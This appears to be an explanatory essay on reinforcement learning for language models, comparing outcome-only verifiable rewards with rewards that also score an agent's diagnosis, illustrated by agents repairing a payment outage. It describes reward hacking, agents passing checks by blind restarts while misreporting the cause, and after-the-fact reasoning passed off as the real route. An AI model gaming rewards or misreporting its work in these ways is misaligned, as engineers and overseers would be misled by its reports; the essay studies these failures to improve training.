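# Right answers from wrong reasoning: outcome-only rewards and rewards that also score the diagnosis

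## How a reward for results trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models often score the final result automatically, with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs the tests that come with a piece of software. These checks do not assess how the model reached its result, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

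An online shop's payment system might run on five services: checkout, fraud screening, currency conversion, the ledger and notifications. Payments start to fail because the ledger service opens database connections and never closes them, so after some hours none remain. Two AI agents (language models that can run commands) work on the problem separately. The first finds the ledger's connection errors in the logs, identifies the leak as the cause and fixes the code that should close the connections. The second restarts one service after another until the alarm stops. Restarting the ledger frees its connections, but the alarm takes a minute to clear. By then the agent has moved on to notifications, so it blames that service in its report. An automatic check then sends test payments through the system. They succeed in both cases, so both agents receive a reward of 1. But the second agent didn't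 fix the leak, and payments will fail again within hours.

### Policy, rollout and verifier

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that chooses what to write or do next. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training on text, describes a basic loop in which the policy generates responses, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser uses the ratings to adjust the policy's weights slightly. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including all its reasoning and actions. The *verifier* is the program or model that checks a rollout and returns its reward.

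In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a trained model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train open language models, replaced that learned scorer with a verification function and named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 in those experiments) and 0 for anything else. In the same project, adding the learned scorer's ratings to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and did worse on grade-school mathematics than the verifiable reward alone.

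One reason to prefer a fixed rule is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the measured reward while the quality that reward was meant to measure stays flat or falls. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system for mathematical reasoning, leaves out a learned scorer because such scorers usually suffer from reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains where a rule can supply the reward, including mathematics, code, formal logic and games, but concedes that a solution may still pass verification without being correct, for example because the tests are weak. This happened with the restarted payment system, where every test payment went through but the test was too short to reveal the leak.

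An agent's reward is a single number that covers many actions. *CUA-SWE* (2026) specifies such a reward for agents that repair software by editing code and operating the running application. The scorer starts from a clean copy of the program, transfers the agent's permitted edits, rebuilds the application and runs the tests. If the repair succeeds, the reward applies to the entire sequence of actions that led to it, including any that did not help.

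### One update on four attempts

A reward becomes a change in the policy by way of the *advantage*, a measure of how much better an attempt scored than the average of the attempts it competes with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that many of these systems use, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares them with one another:

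advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one policy makes four attempts at the payment fault and the verifier returns 1, 1, 0, 0.

| What the attempt did | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs, named the ledger leak, repaired it | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | more likely |
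| Restarted services, blamed notifications | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | more likely |
| Blamed fraud screening and switched it off; payments still failed | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | less likely |
| Named the ledger leak, mistyped the repair; payments still failed | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | less likely |

The mean is 2/4 = 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the average squared distance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. A verifier that gave rewards of 1 and −1, as in *DAPO*, would produce the same advantages, because these two steps remove the scale of the rewards.

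The choice of formula changes the size of the advantages here but not their signs. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of attempts when it computes the standard deviation, as above; dividing by one fewer, which is also common, would give advantages of about ±0.87. Lambert also reports, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a proposal to leave out the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts barely differ. The advantages would then be ±0.5. Under all three conventions, the restarts and the proper repair receive the same advantage.

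The update works token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token in an attempt, the training program divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the policy wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage. Raising this product makes tokens from above-average attempts more probable and tokens from below-average attempts less probable. A limit, or *clip*, removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, says the limit is usually about 20% either way. A token with probability 0.01 could therefore rise to roughly 0.012 from one batch of attempts, and these changes add up over thousands of batches.

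In the standard form of GRPO with a reward for results, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The sentence that blames the notification service receives +1, like the restart that freed the connections. The correct sentence about the ledger leak in the attempt with the typing error receives −1. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, measured how often steps get the wrong sign in mathematics. They used a policy already trained with GRPO to answer 500 competition problems. Another language model split each answer into steps and judged every step without being told whether the final answer was right. In correctly answered problems, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but received a positive advantage, while in wrongly answered problems, 51.5% of the steps were right but received a negative one. These figures depend on the judging model, but the gap is large. On this evidence, a reward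 for results more often penalizes sound steps in failed attempts than it rewards wrong steps in successful ones.

Training may still work despite this. A step that helps more often than it hurts will appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many groups, training should on average make the model more likely to take it. Training should also make the model more likely to restart services, if restarting works often enough.

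### When every attempt scores the same

If all four attempts restore payments, the mean is 1, so every reward minus the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, and training programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If all four fail, the mean is 0 and the advantages are again 0. In both cases the rewards contribute nothing to the update, although a separate penalty for drifting away from the original model still applies if the developer includes one.

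Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group of N attempts is mixed. If the policy succeeds with probability p, that chance is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

If a policy has even odds of solving a task, four attempts have an 87.5% chance of including both a success and a failure. If it succeeds nine times in ten, that chance falls to about 34%, so the task yields fewer useful comparisons as the policy improves. In a run on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, Yu and colleagues found no usable difference in reward in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share grew from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

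Verma started a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, and the average reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps. He concludes that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does some of the time. So if a model's early successes on diagnosis tasks come mostly from restarting things, those are the successes that training can amplify.

Developers have several ways to avoid uniform groups. *DAPO* discards tasks on which all attempts passed or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. *SETA* (2026), which covers agents that work in a computer's command line, rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. Neither method distinguishes a lucky repair from an informed one. If four attempts pass every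 test, two by diagnosis and two by restarting, *SETA* gives all four the same reward and *DAPO* discards the group.

### Three meanings of "wrong reasoning"

People who say that a model was right for the wrong reasons may have any of three faults in mind.

**The stated cause is false.** The agent blames notifications when the ledger was at fault. *ContextRL* (2026) includes a similar case, a school physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model chose the correct option, but in its reasoning it described one pair as attracting, with north facing south, when the picture showed two south poles repelling each other. Measuring this kind of error requires a record of the true cause. In software this is often easy to get, because an experimenter can plant a fault and compare the agent's diagnosis with it.

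**The stated steps are invalid.** Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, define a "flawed positive" as an attempt that reaches the correct final answer with at least one logically invalid step. Using a language model as judge, they found that 20–40% of three models' correct attempts at a set of mathematics problems were flawed positives. Yu and colleagues' much lower figure of 6.6% is compatible with this because it counts steps rather than attempts. If each step independently had that chance of being invalid, about 29% of five-step solutions would contain at least one invalid step. The results also depend on what the judge counts as a flaw, so in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), two language models graded 239 correct solutions on a scale that separates harmless slips from flaws the answer depends on. They agreed on 228.

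**The stated reasoning is sound but did not produce the answer.** Suppose the restarting agent notices which restart helped, then goes back to the logs and writes an account of the leak as though it had reasoned its way there. The cause is true and every step follows, so reading the account more carefully would not expose the problem. A researcher has to intervene on the model. In one technique, which Yu and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, the researcher masks parts of the reasoning and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. If it hardly changes, the masked text probably had little effect on the answer.

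When a model repairs faults, the main concern is that it will name a false cause, because engineers use its diagnosis after it has finished to decide which code to rewrite and whether the incident is over. Invalid steps and after-the-fact reasoning also matter, but they need to be measured separately. A low rate of invalid steps is not evidence that the causes are true, and a model that always names the right service may still have found it by restarting everything.

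### Rewards for the result and rewards for the route

An *outcome-only reward* depends only on whether the final result passes the check. A model can learn less from it when the check is easier to pass by guessing. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge whether submitted programs were correct, and in a trial run it rewarded only the verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were incorrect, the model could earn a high reward by favouring that verdict without testing the programs. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

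A *process reward* depends on the reasoning or steps that led to the result. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model scores every step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. Two steps in the same attempt can therefore have different advantages. In the paper's comparison on a small model, scoring the steps worked better than scoring the outcome.

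A *diagnosis* is the cause of a fault as the policy states it, before the fix or together with it. A *diagnosis-weighted reward* gives separate weight to how correct or well supported that statement is. In its simplest form,

reward = a × (score for the result) + b × (score for the diagnosis)

where a and b are weights that the developer chooses. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) comes close to this in training an agent to find security flaws in code. Its reward adds up scores for the verdict, for the evidence the agent cites and for the class of weakness it names, with the verdict counting most. The developers of *Beyond the Verdict* went another way after their trial run. They pay for evidence that a computer can execute, such as an input on which the program fails, and pay nothing for a correct written diagnosis.

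A *lucky success* is an attempt that passes the check although its diagnosis or reasoning is wrong. An *unfaithful fix* is a change that passes without removing the cause, or that does not follow from the stated diagnosis. The agent that restarted services produced both, but each can occur alone. An agent might correctly identify the ledger leak but only schedule a restart every hour, which is an unfaithful fix. Another might have a lucky success by blaming a slow network, rewriting the connection code to cope with it, and accidentally closing the leak, which removes the fault.

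Researchers disagree about whether rewarding results is enough. Some think it is, provided the checks are good, because a policy that misunderstands faults will fail too often to keep earning rewards. Others want to score the diagnosis as well, so that the agent that found the leak gets a higher reward than the one that restarted everything. Sceptics of that proposal answer that a policy may game this score too, by learning to write convincing diagnoses without getting better at finding causes.

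## The case for rewarding results alone

A developer who rewards only results will sometimes reward lucky successes. Supporters think this does little harm in the long run, because an agent that has found the ledger leak should restore payments more often than one that blames notifications. The developer also doesn't have to judge the agent's reasoning, a task that usually costs more than running a test and is harder to get right.

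### Why right reasoning earns more on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this intuition into a theorem about GRPO. An attempt in their set-up has correct or incorrect reasoning and a correct or incorrect answer, and only the answer affects the reward, which is 1 or 0. They make three assumptions:

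- Correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They call this the "logic prior" and attribute it to the knowledge a model gains in its initial training on text.
- The attempts at a task include both successes and failures.
- The group of attempts is large enough for its average reward to lie close to the true average.

Let a be the chance that an attempt with right reasoning succeeds, b the chance that an attempt with wrong reasoning succeeds, and s the share of attempts with right reasoning. (These are not the weights a and b in the formula for a diagnosis-weighted reward.) The average reward in a large group is then

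m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus m. Attempts with right reasoning earn a on average, so their expected advantage is

a − m = (1 − s)(a − b)

Attempts with wrong reasoning earn b on average, so theirs is

b − m = −s(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Wen and colleagues conclude that each update makes right reasoning more likely on average, so s keeps rising.

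Suppose right reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, wrong reasoning succeeds 50% of the time, and only a fifth of attempts reason correctly. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. A hundred attempts would typically divide like this:

| Reasoning | Result | Attempts | Advantage of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Success | 18 | +0.42 | +7.56 |
| Right | Failure | 2 | −0.58 | −1.16 |
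| Wrong | Success | 40 | +0.42 | +16.80 |
| Wrong | Failure | 40 | −0.58 | −23.20 |

The 20 attempts with right reasoning have a combined advantage of +6.40, or +0.32 each on average. The 80 with wrong reasoning have −6.40, or −0.08 each.

Of the 58 successes, 40 are lucky, and each of those still receives +0.42. The average for wrong reasoning is below zero only because wrong reasoning also fails 40 times. The theorem therefore depends on wrong reasoning failing often enough, and on the verifier detecting those failures.

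The expected advantage of wrong reasoning falls as the rest of the group improves. If s reaches 0.8 while a and b stay the same, the average reward is 0.82, so a lucky success receives only +0.18 and wrong reasoning's expected advantage drops to −0.32.

However, the derivation works for any property that correlates with success, not just correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues applied it to answer length in the paper's 2025 version, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why models write longer answers as training proceeds. They added that the extra length on simple problems may be a bias that training has reinforced.

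### Counting only solutions with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues looked for the increase in right reasoning that the theorem predicts after training on results. They did not measure a or b.

Their experiments respond to a challenge from Yue and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem gives the correct answer. Trained models did better than the original models with few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them with many. On this evidence, training might only help a model find answers in fewer attempts when it could already find them with more.

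Wen and colleagues objected that a model with a thousand attempts at a short numerical answer will sometimes get it right by luck. In one contest problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the original model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the correct answer, 480.

They therefore introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A solution counts only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning. If D of G solutions meet both conditions, the chance that K solutions drawn at random include at least one of them is

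1 − (ways to choose K from the other G − D) / (ways to choose K from all G)

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with *DAPO* on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution three times, checking for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand and repeated the evaluation with two other judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

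The table below uses majority verdicts from gpt-oss-120b on 1,024 solutions per problem. The problems come from AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers.

| Problems solved at least once (of 30) | AIME 2024, before training | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before training | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
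| Correct answer and approved reasoning | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |

The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the original model's training data ended. Training seems to make little difference there if only the answers are scored, but the number of problems with an approved solution rises from 9 to 23. In one especially clear case, the original model answered a problem correctly 160 times and the trained model 154 times, yet the judge approved none of the original model's solutions and 136 of the trained model's.

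The same data also partly count against outcome-only rewards. Across all 30,720 solutions for the 2024 contest, the number with a correct answer and approved reasoning rose from 1,717 to 9,149 after training. But the number with a correct answer and rejected reasoning also rose, from 970 to 6,495, or from 3% of all attempts to 21%. On one problem the trained model was right 1,010 times out of 1,024, but the judge approved only 48 of those solutions. The approved share of correct answers fell from 64% to 58% on the 2024 contest, though it rose from 49% to 83% on the 2025 contest. The fall may partly reflect harder problems that the original model rarely solved. Wen and colleagues expected b to decline during training, but if the judge is right, wrong reasoning on the 2024 problems led to correct answers more often afterwards.

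Results elsewhere were weaker. On two easier problem sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, the original model could already produce approved solutions given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. In another comparison, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was not clearly better at large K than the model it started from, even by CoT-Pass@K. That starting model had already learned from the solutions of a stronger reasoning model, so it may have had less room to improve.

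For programming, Wen and colleagues did not judge the reasoning. They argued that running a program leaves little room for guesswork and used ordinary Pass@K, which improved on most versions of a coding benchmark. Their argument is plausible for a program that must pass many tests, but less so for a live system, where a restart can clear the alarm even if the diagnosis is wrong.

### What happened during training

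Wen and colleagues repeated the *DAPO* training run to see when the reasoning improved. Their model answered about 44% of AIME 2024 problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with over 50% for the original. Within the first 20 steps, it was already producing more correct answers with approved reasoning on that contest. On the training problems, the average share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose throughout the run.

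After about 400 steps, the model answered most training problems correctly almost every time. But on the median problem, the judge approved only about 70% of the solutions with correct answers. When every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are 0, so a reward for results can no longer correct the solutions the judge did not approve. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the 2025 version, they also reported that answers improved faster than reasoning on the harder training problems.

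Another of their experiments, which relied less on the judge, trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of the run. Copies that imitated later solutions did better on new problems, and those that imitated the final model's solutions matched its first-attempt accuracy. Copies also learned a good deal from solutions that the judge had rejected. Wen and colleagues explain this by noting that the trained model's flawed solutions were longer than the original model's and had fewer severe errors. That may be right, but the experiment scored the copies mainly on their answers, so it is stronger evidence that the solutions were useful for training than that their reasoning was sound.

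### How far the judge's errors matter

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges notice mistakes. They took 720 solutions in which newer models had reached the right answer and made small changes to each. Wen and colleagues' original judge approved 90% of the unaltered solutions, 92% of the versions with one number changed in the middle of the reasoning, and 71% of the versions with only the final answer changed. Two larger judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also missed the altered number in the middle.

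A lenient reader might forgive a wrong number in a minor line, and nobody checked by hand whether each one affected later steps. But the judge approves 71% of solutions with a wrong final answer, so it doesn't check solutions reliably.

The tolerance for wrong answers does not affect CoT-Pass@K, which counts only solutions with correct answers. Missed errors in the reasoning matter more, and they probably favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues say its mistakes were fewer and subtler than the original model's, so a judge that catches only glaring errors would miss a larger share of them. With 1,024 attempts per problem, one mistaken approval is also enough to count the problem as solved.

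Discarding every problem with five or fewer approved solutions tests how much the gap depends on stray approvals. In gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, this changes the trained model's lead from 23 against 9 to 16 against 8 on AIME 2025, and from 23 against 15 to 20 against 11 on AIME 2024. Stray approvals therefore can't explain the gap, although a consistent bias toward the trained model's longer, tidier solutions could explain part of it. The 70% figure for the training problems is less certain. It may be too high because the judge misses subtle errors, or too low because the judge sometimes rejects sound work.

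Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the measure is much less useful on newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring approved reasoning lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models, but by only 4.1 for newer ones. Newer models may reason better, or their errors may be too subtle for the judges to catch. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, so the clearest support for the theorem still comes from an older model.

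### Cheap checks and costly judges

Even someone who doubts the theorem might reward results alone for practical reasons. The two models produced about 30,000 correct solutions on the two AIME contests alone, so judging each solution three times takes more than 90,000 readings by a language model. Checking an answer only requires comparing two numbers.

DeepSeek-AI made the best-known case against process rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an early reasoning model. The company had tried process reward models and abandoned them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and people can't label enough examples. Third, a learned scorer encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the system. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged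 that such scorers can help rank finished answers, but it didn't think the benefit justified the extra computation during large-scale training.

This was a change from *DeepSeekMath*, the company's earlier project, where scoring the steps had worked better on a small model. The reasons also reflect the scorers available at the time, and they apply less to tasks where correctness is much easier to judge, such as those with planted software faults.

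In software, the preference for rewarding results remains strong. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. For program repair, they recommend basing the main reward on execution (compiling the program and running its tests) whenever a patch can be tested. They recommend using other scores only to make the feedback more frequent or the training more stable.

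They argue that execution measures what a program does, while scores from the substitutes may not reflect its behavior. A patch may closely resemble the reference solution and still be wrong, and a learned judge may be open to reward hacking. They also warn against adding scores together so that a good secondary score can make up for failed tests. One system they describe avoids this by rewarding reasoning only after the code has passed the tests.

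Masud and colleagues acknowledge that execution is sometimes a poor guide. Tests for a large code repository can take a lot of resources to run, and a security repair may have no reliable test at all. They ran no experiments, so their recommendation summarises existing practice. It also covers only whether the patch works, not the diagnosis.

Tests also let some wrong programs through. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this problem with a derivation much like the one above. It subtracts the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong solution from the chance that it accepts a right one. Right solutions spread during training if the difference is positive, and wrong ones spread if it is negative; if it is zero, there is no systematic change. On this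 account, a verifier can make many mistakes and still train a model towards right solutions.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested that prediction in a preregistered analysis using imperfect sets of software tests. The share of wrong solutions that passed shrank in one of the three families it studied and stayed flat in the other two. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of outcome-only rewards, but the wrong solutions mostly persisted, and nearly half of the reward that the tests gave in error went to programs with real bugs.

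### The condition that a clearly exceeds b

Comparing whole attempts can miss problems in individual steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows that training on results reinforces a step only if taking it raises the chance of success. When every correct step clearly raises that chance, training reaches a successful solution in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the solution's length. Otherwise, training can settle on a wrong method.

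They prove this with a small example. A model receives a 1 or a 2 with equal probability and writes two more digits. The verifier always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only if the model received a 1, and it rejects mixed pairs. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability 0.2 each time. An answer that starts with 1 is accepted 20% of the time, because the second digit must also be 1, while an answer that starts with 2 is accepted 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Training therefore favours 2, until the model always writes 2, 2 and is right half the time. It learns the correct method only if it starts out writing 1 more than a third of the time.

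In this example the correct method always works, and the others together work only a third of the time. Training still goes wrong even though a is far above b, because the model seldom completes the correct method. Unlike a real language model, the model in the proof chooses each digit independently of the one before, so the result is a warning about weak starting models and can't be used to predict how training will go for strong ones.

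One wrong method can also succeed much more often than the average b. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, suppose 30 of the 80 attempts with wrong reasoning restart every service and succeed 95% of the time. If the other 50 succeed 23% of the time, b is still 0.5 and the average reward is still 0.58. But restarting has an expected advantage of +0.37, compared with +0.32 for right reasoning. As restarting replaces the less successful guesses, b rises towards 0.95 and can exceed a.

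A developer can prevent this with a stricter verifier. If the payment test ran long enough for the leak to return, restarting would fail the test and b would fall. With a short test, b can stay close to a, and the training signal almost disappears. For example, if a = 0.9, b = 0.85 and a fifth of attempts have correct reasoning, the expected advantages are only +0.04 for right reasoning and −0.01 for wrong. Unlimited retries would raise b further.

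## The case for scoring the diagnosis as well

On a live system, a wrong diagnosis often doesn't lead to failure, because the agent can try again. If it restarts the wrong service, it loses a minute, sees that the alarm is still on and restarts another. This weakens the argument for rewarding results alone, which depends on wrong diagnoses leading to failure. People who want to score the diagnosis argue that a working system is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the fault, so a developer who wants understanding has to reward it separately.

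### How retries erase the signal

Suppose one of the shop's five services has crashed. Restarting it clears the alarm, and restarting a healthy service does no harm. An agent that knows which service crashed succeeds every time. An agent that doesn't know can restart services in random order, without repeats, up to a limit of k restarts. The crashed service is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so this agent succeeds with probability k/5. Knowing which service crashed therefore raises the probability of success by 1 − k/5.

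In Wen and colleagues' derivation, the size of this gap determines how strongly training favours right reasoning. The table shows advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, for a case where a fifth of the attempts start from knowledge of the cause.

| Restart limit (k) | Guessing succeeds | Gap | Expected advantage of knowing | Expected advantage of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
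| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.64 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.48 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five restarts, every attempt passes, so the result doesn't show which agent knew the cause. A stricter check wouldn't help, because the crashed service really is running again and even a week-long test would pass both agents. This differs from a leak that a short test misses, which a longer test could catch.

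The arithmetic assumes that the agent remembers what it has tried. According to *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of agents that use tools over many steps, an agent choosing among b candidates needs b tries on average if it may repeat itself and (b + 1)/2 if it eliminates candidates. For five services, that is five tries against three. An agent that forgets which services it has restarted would still fail about a third of the time after five restarts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some signal would remain.

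The retry argument is also weaker for longer tasks. The same study gives a formula for the probability of guessing through several problems in a row with one shared limit on errors. If the agent may make four wrong restarts in total, guessing always gets it through one crash, but gets it through two with probability 15/25 (0.6) and through three with probability 35/125 (0.28). The argument is strongest for short incidents with few suspects and quick feedback.

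Li, Wang and colleagues (*EnGRICH*, 2026) describe a similar problem in models that judge which of two answers is better. They argue that outcome rewards work well in mathematics and coding because a policy rarely finds a correct solution by chance among so many possible ones. A judge with two options can choose correctly after writing an unreliable critique, and training then reinforces that critique. Diagnosing an outage with five suspects and several retries is closer to judging two answers than to solving a hard programming problem.

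### Faults that return and faults that look alike

An agent can get a shop's payments working again and still blame the wrong service for the leak that broke them. The shop might not care while payments work, but if the leak returns, the agent's report will send the engineers to the wrong service.

An agent that has learned only to restart services will also encounter faults that need a different fix. In *MIRR*, a 2026 hackathon project, the developer Utkarsh Bahuguna (u7k4rs6 on GitHub) simulates five services with one hidden fault, noisy measurements and a limit of 30 steps. A restart fixes a crashed service permanently, but a memory leak returns four steps after a restart. Restarting does nothing for an overloaded service, which needs more capacity. After a faulty software release, a restart makes matters worse, and the agent has to go back to the previous version.

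Three remedies and five services make 15 combinations. Five random tries would find the right one a third of the time, and an agent that tried them one by one would need eight tries on average. It could still finish within 30 steps if mistakes were harmless, but some of its restarts would damage the system. A policy trained only on crashes, with five restarts each time, would have had no reason to learn which restarts do harm.

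Supporters of outcome-only rewards can answer that the check should look for such damage. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 repair tasks on realistic business applications, does this. After the agent finishes, traffic continues for three minutes. The verifier also restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, and confirms that the repair is still in place. One of the benchmark's failure categories is a repair that held when the agent declared it complete but not afterwards. Fu and colleagues don't score the stated cause, because they found simple text-matching checks brittle and didn't want to rely on a model as judge.

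Checks like these remove many lucky successes, and a developer who has the resources to run them should probably start there. But they test only the fault at hand, and when a restart is the right remedy, they can't distinguish an agent that diagnosed the fault from one that guessed. A correct diagnosis isn't enough by itself either. Fu and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, R2Act, in which agents took an invalid recovery action in 39.5–62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. Most proposals therefore combine the reward for the result with a score for the diagnosis.

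### Adding a score for the diagnosis

The simplest combination is the weighted sum of the two scores, here with the weight on the result fixed at 1:

R = y + w × d

Here y is 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it fails, d is the diagnosis score, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the developer gives d.

The timing of the diagnosis matters because an agent that may wait until the end can guess, watch which restart clears the alarm, and then name that service. In *MIRR*, the agent is supposed to commit to a cause before it changes anything. Even then, an agent that names one of five services at random will be right a fifth of the time. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding the root cause of errors in data systems, defines a lucky guess as a right answer that the agent asserts before it has covered the relevant evidence. A developer with a list of that evidence can set d to 0 for such guesses.

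The weight determines whether a well-diagnosed failure can earn more than a lucky success. Suppose a failed attempt has diagnosis score d₁ and a successful one has d₂. The failure earns w × d₁ and the success earns 1 + w × d₂, so the failure ranks higher if

w × (d₁ − d₂) > 1

The two diagnosis scores can differ by at most 1, so if w is below 1, the inequality can never hold and every pass scores higher than every failure. At w = 1, a perfectly diagnosed failure ties with a pass whose diagnosis scored 0, and above 1 the failure scores higher. If a judge gives the lucky agent 0.5 for a plausible account, w has to exceed 2 for the perfectly diagnosed failure to score higher.

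The four attempts at the payment fault show how the weight affects training. The table gives each attempt's reward minus the group's mean.

| Attempt | y | d | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the ledger leak, repaired it | 1 | 1 | +0.55 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Restarted services, blamed notifications | 1 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Blamed fraud screening, payments still failed | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
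| Named the ledger leak, mistyped the repair | 0 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

At w = 0.1, training encourages the agent that restarted services almost as much as the one that repaired the leak. At w = 0.5, the restart's advantage is still positive but only a third as large as the repair's. Training discourages the restart only when w exceeds 1, and the mistyped repair then scores higher than the restart. These results depend on the other attempts in the group. In a group with three informed repairs and one lucky one, the lucky attempt scores below the mean at any positive w.

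A developer might reasonably want the mistyped repair to score higher, since an engineer who reads the diagnosis can correct the typing error in seconds. But the policy could learn to name causes well and neglect repairs. If w is below 1, no single failure can outscore a success, and most of the designs below are meant to provide the same guarantee in other ways.

### When the weight is too small

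Giving the diagnosis a low weight protects the result, but guessing may still bring more reward than investigating, because reading logs takes time and a proper repair can go wrong in ways that a restart can't.

Suppose an agent that investigates names the right cause in 90% of attempts and restores payments in 70%, always after a right diagnosis. In the other 20% it knows the cause but runs out of time or makes a mistake in the code. An agent that guesses names a service at random, so it is right 20% of the time, and then restarts all five if it has to, which always works. Their average rewards are

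- investigating: 0.7 + 0.9w
- guessing: 1 + 0.2w

At w = 0.2, investigating averages a reward of 0.88 and guessing averages 1.04. If half the attempts in a large group use each method, the mean is 0.96, so guessing has an expected advantage of +0.08 and investigating −0.08. Training therefore makes the policy guess more, even though the developer is scoring the diagnosis. At w = 0.6, investigating averages 1.24 and guessing 1.12, so training favours investigation. The two averages are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, or w ≈ 0.43.

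In general, w has to exceed

(pass rate of guessing − pass rate of investigating) / (diagnosis score of investigating − diagnosis score of guessing)

The break-even weight falls when the agent has fewer restarts. With four, guessing passes 80% of the time and the break-even weight is about 0.14. With three, guessing passes 60% of the time, and investigating earns more reward even without a diagnosis score. If investigation is unreliable, there may be no suitable weight. An agent that names the cause 90% of the time but completes only a quarter of its repairs would need a weight of about 1.07 to match guessing with five free restarts. At that weight, a well-diagnosed failure can score higher than a lucky success.

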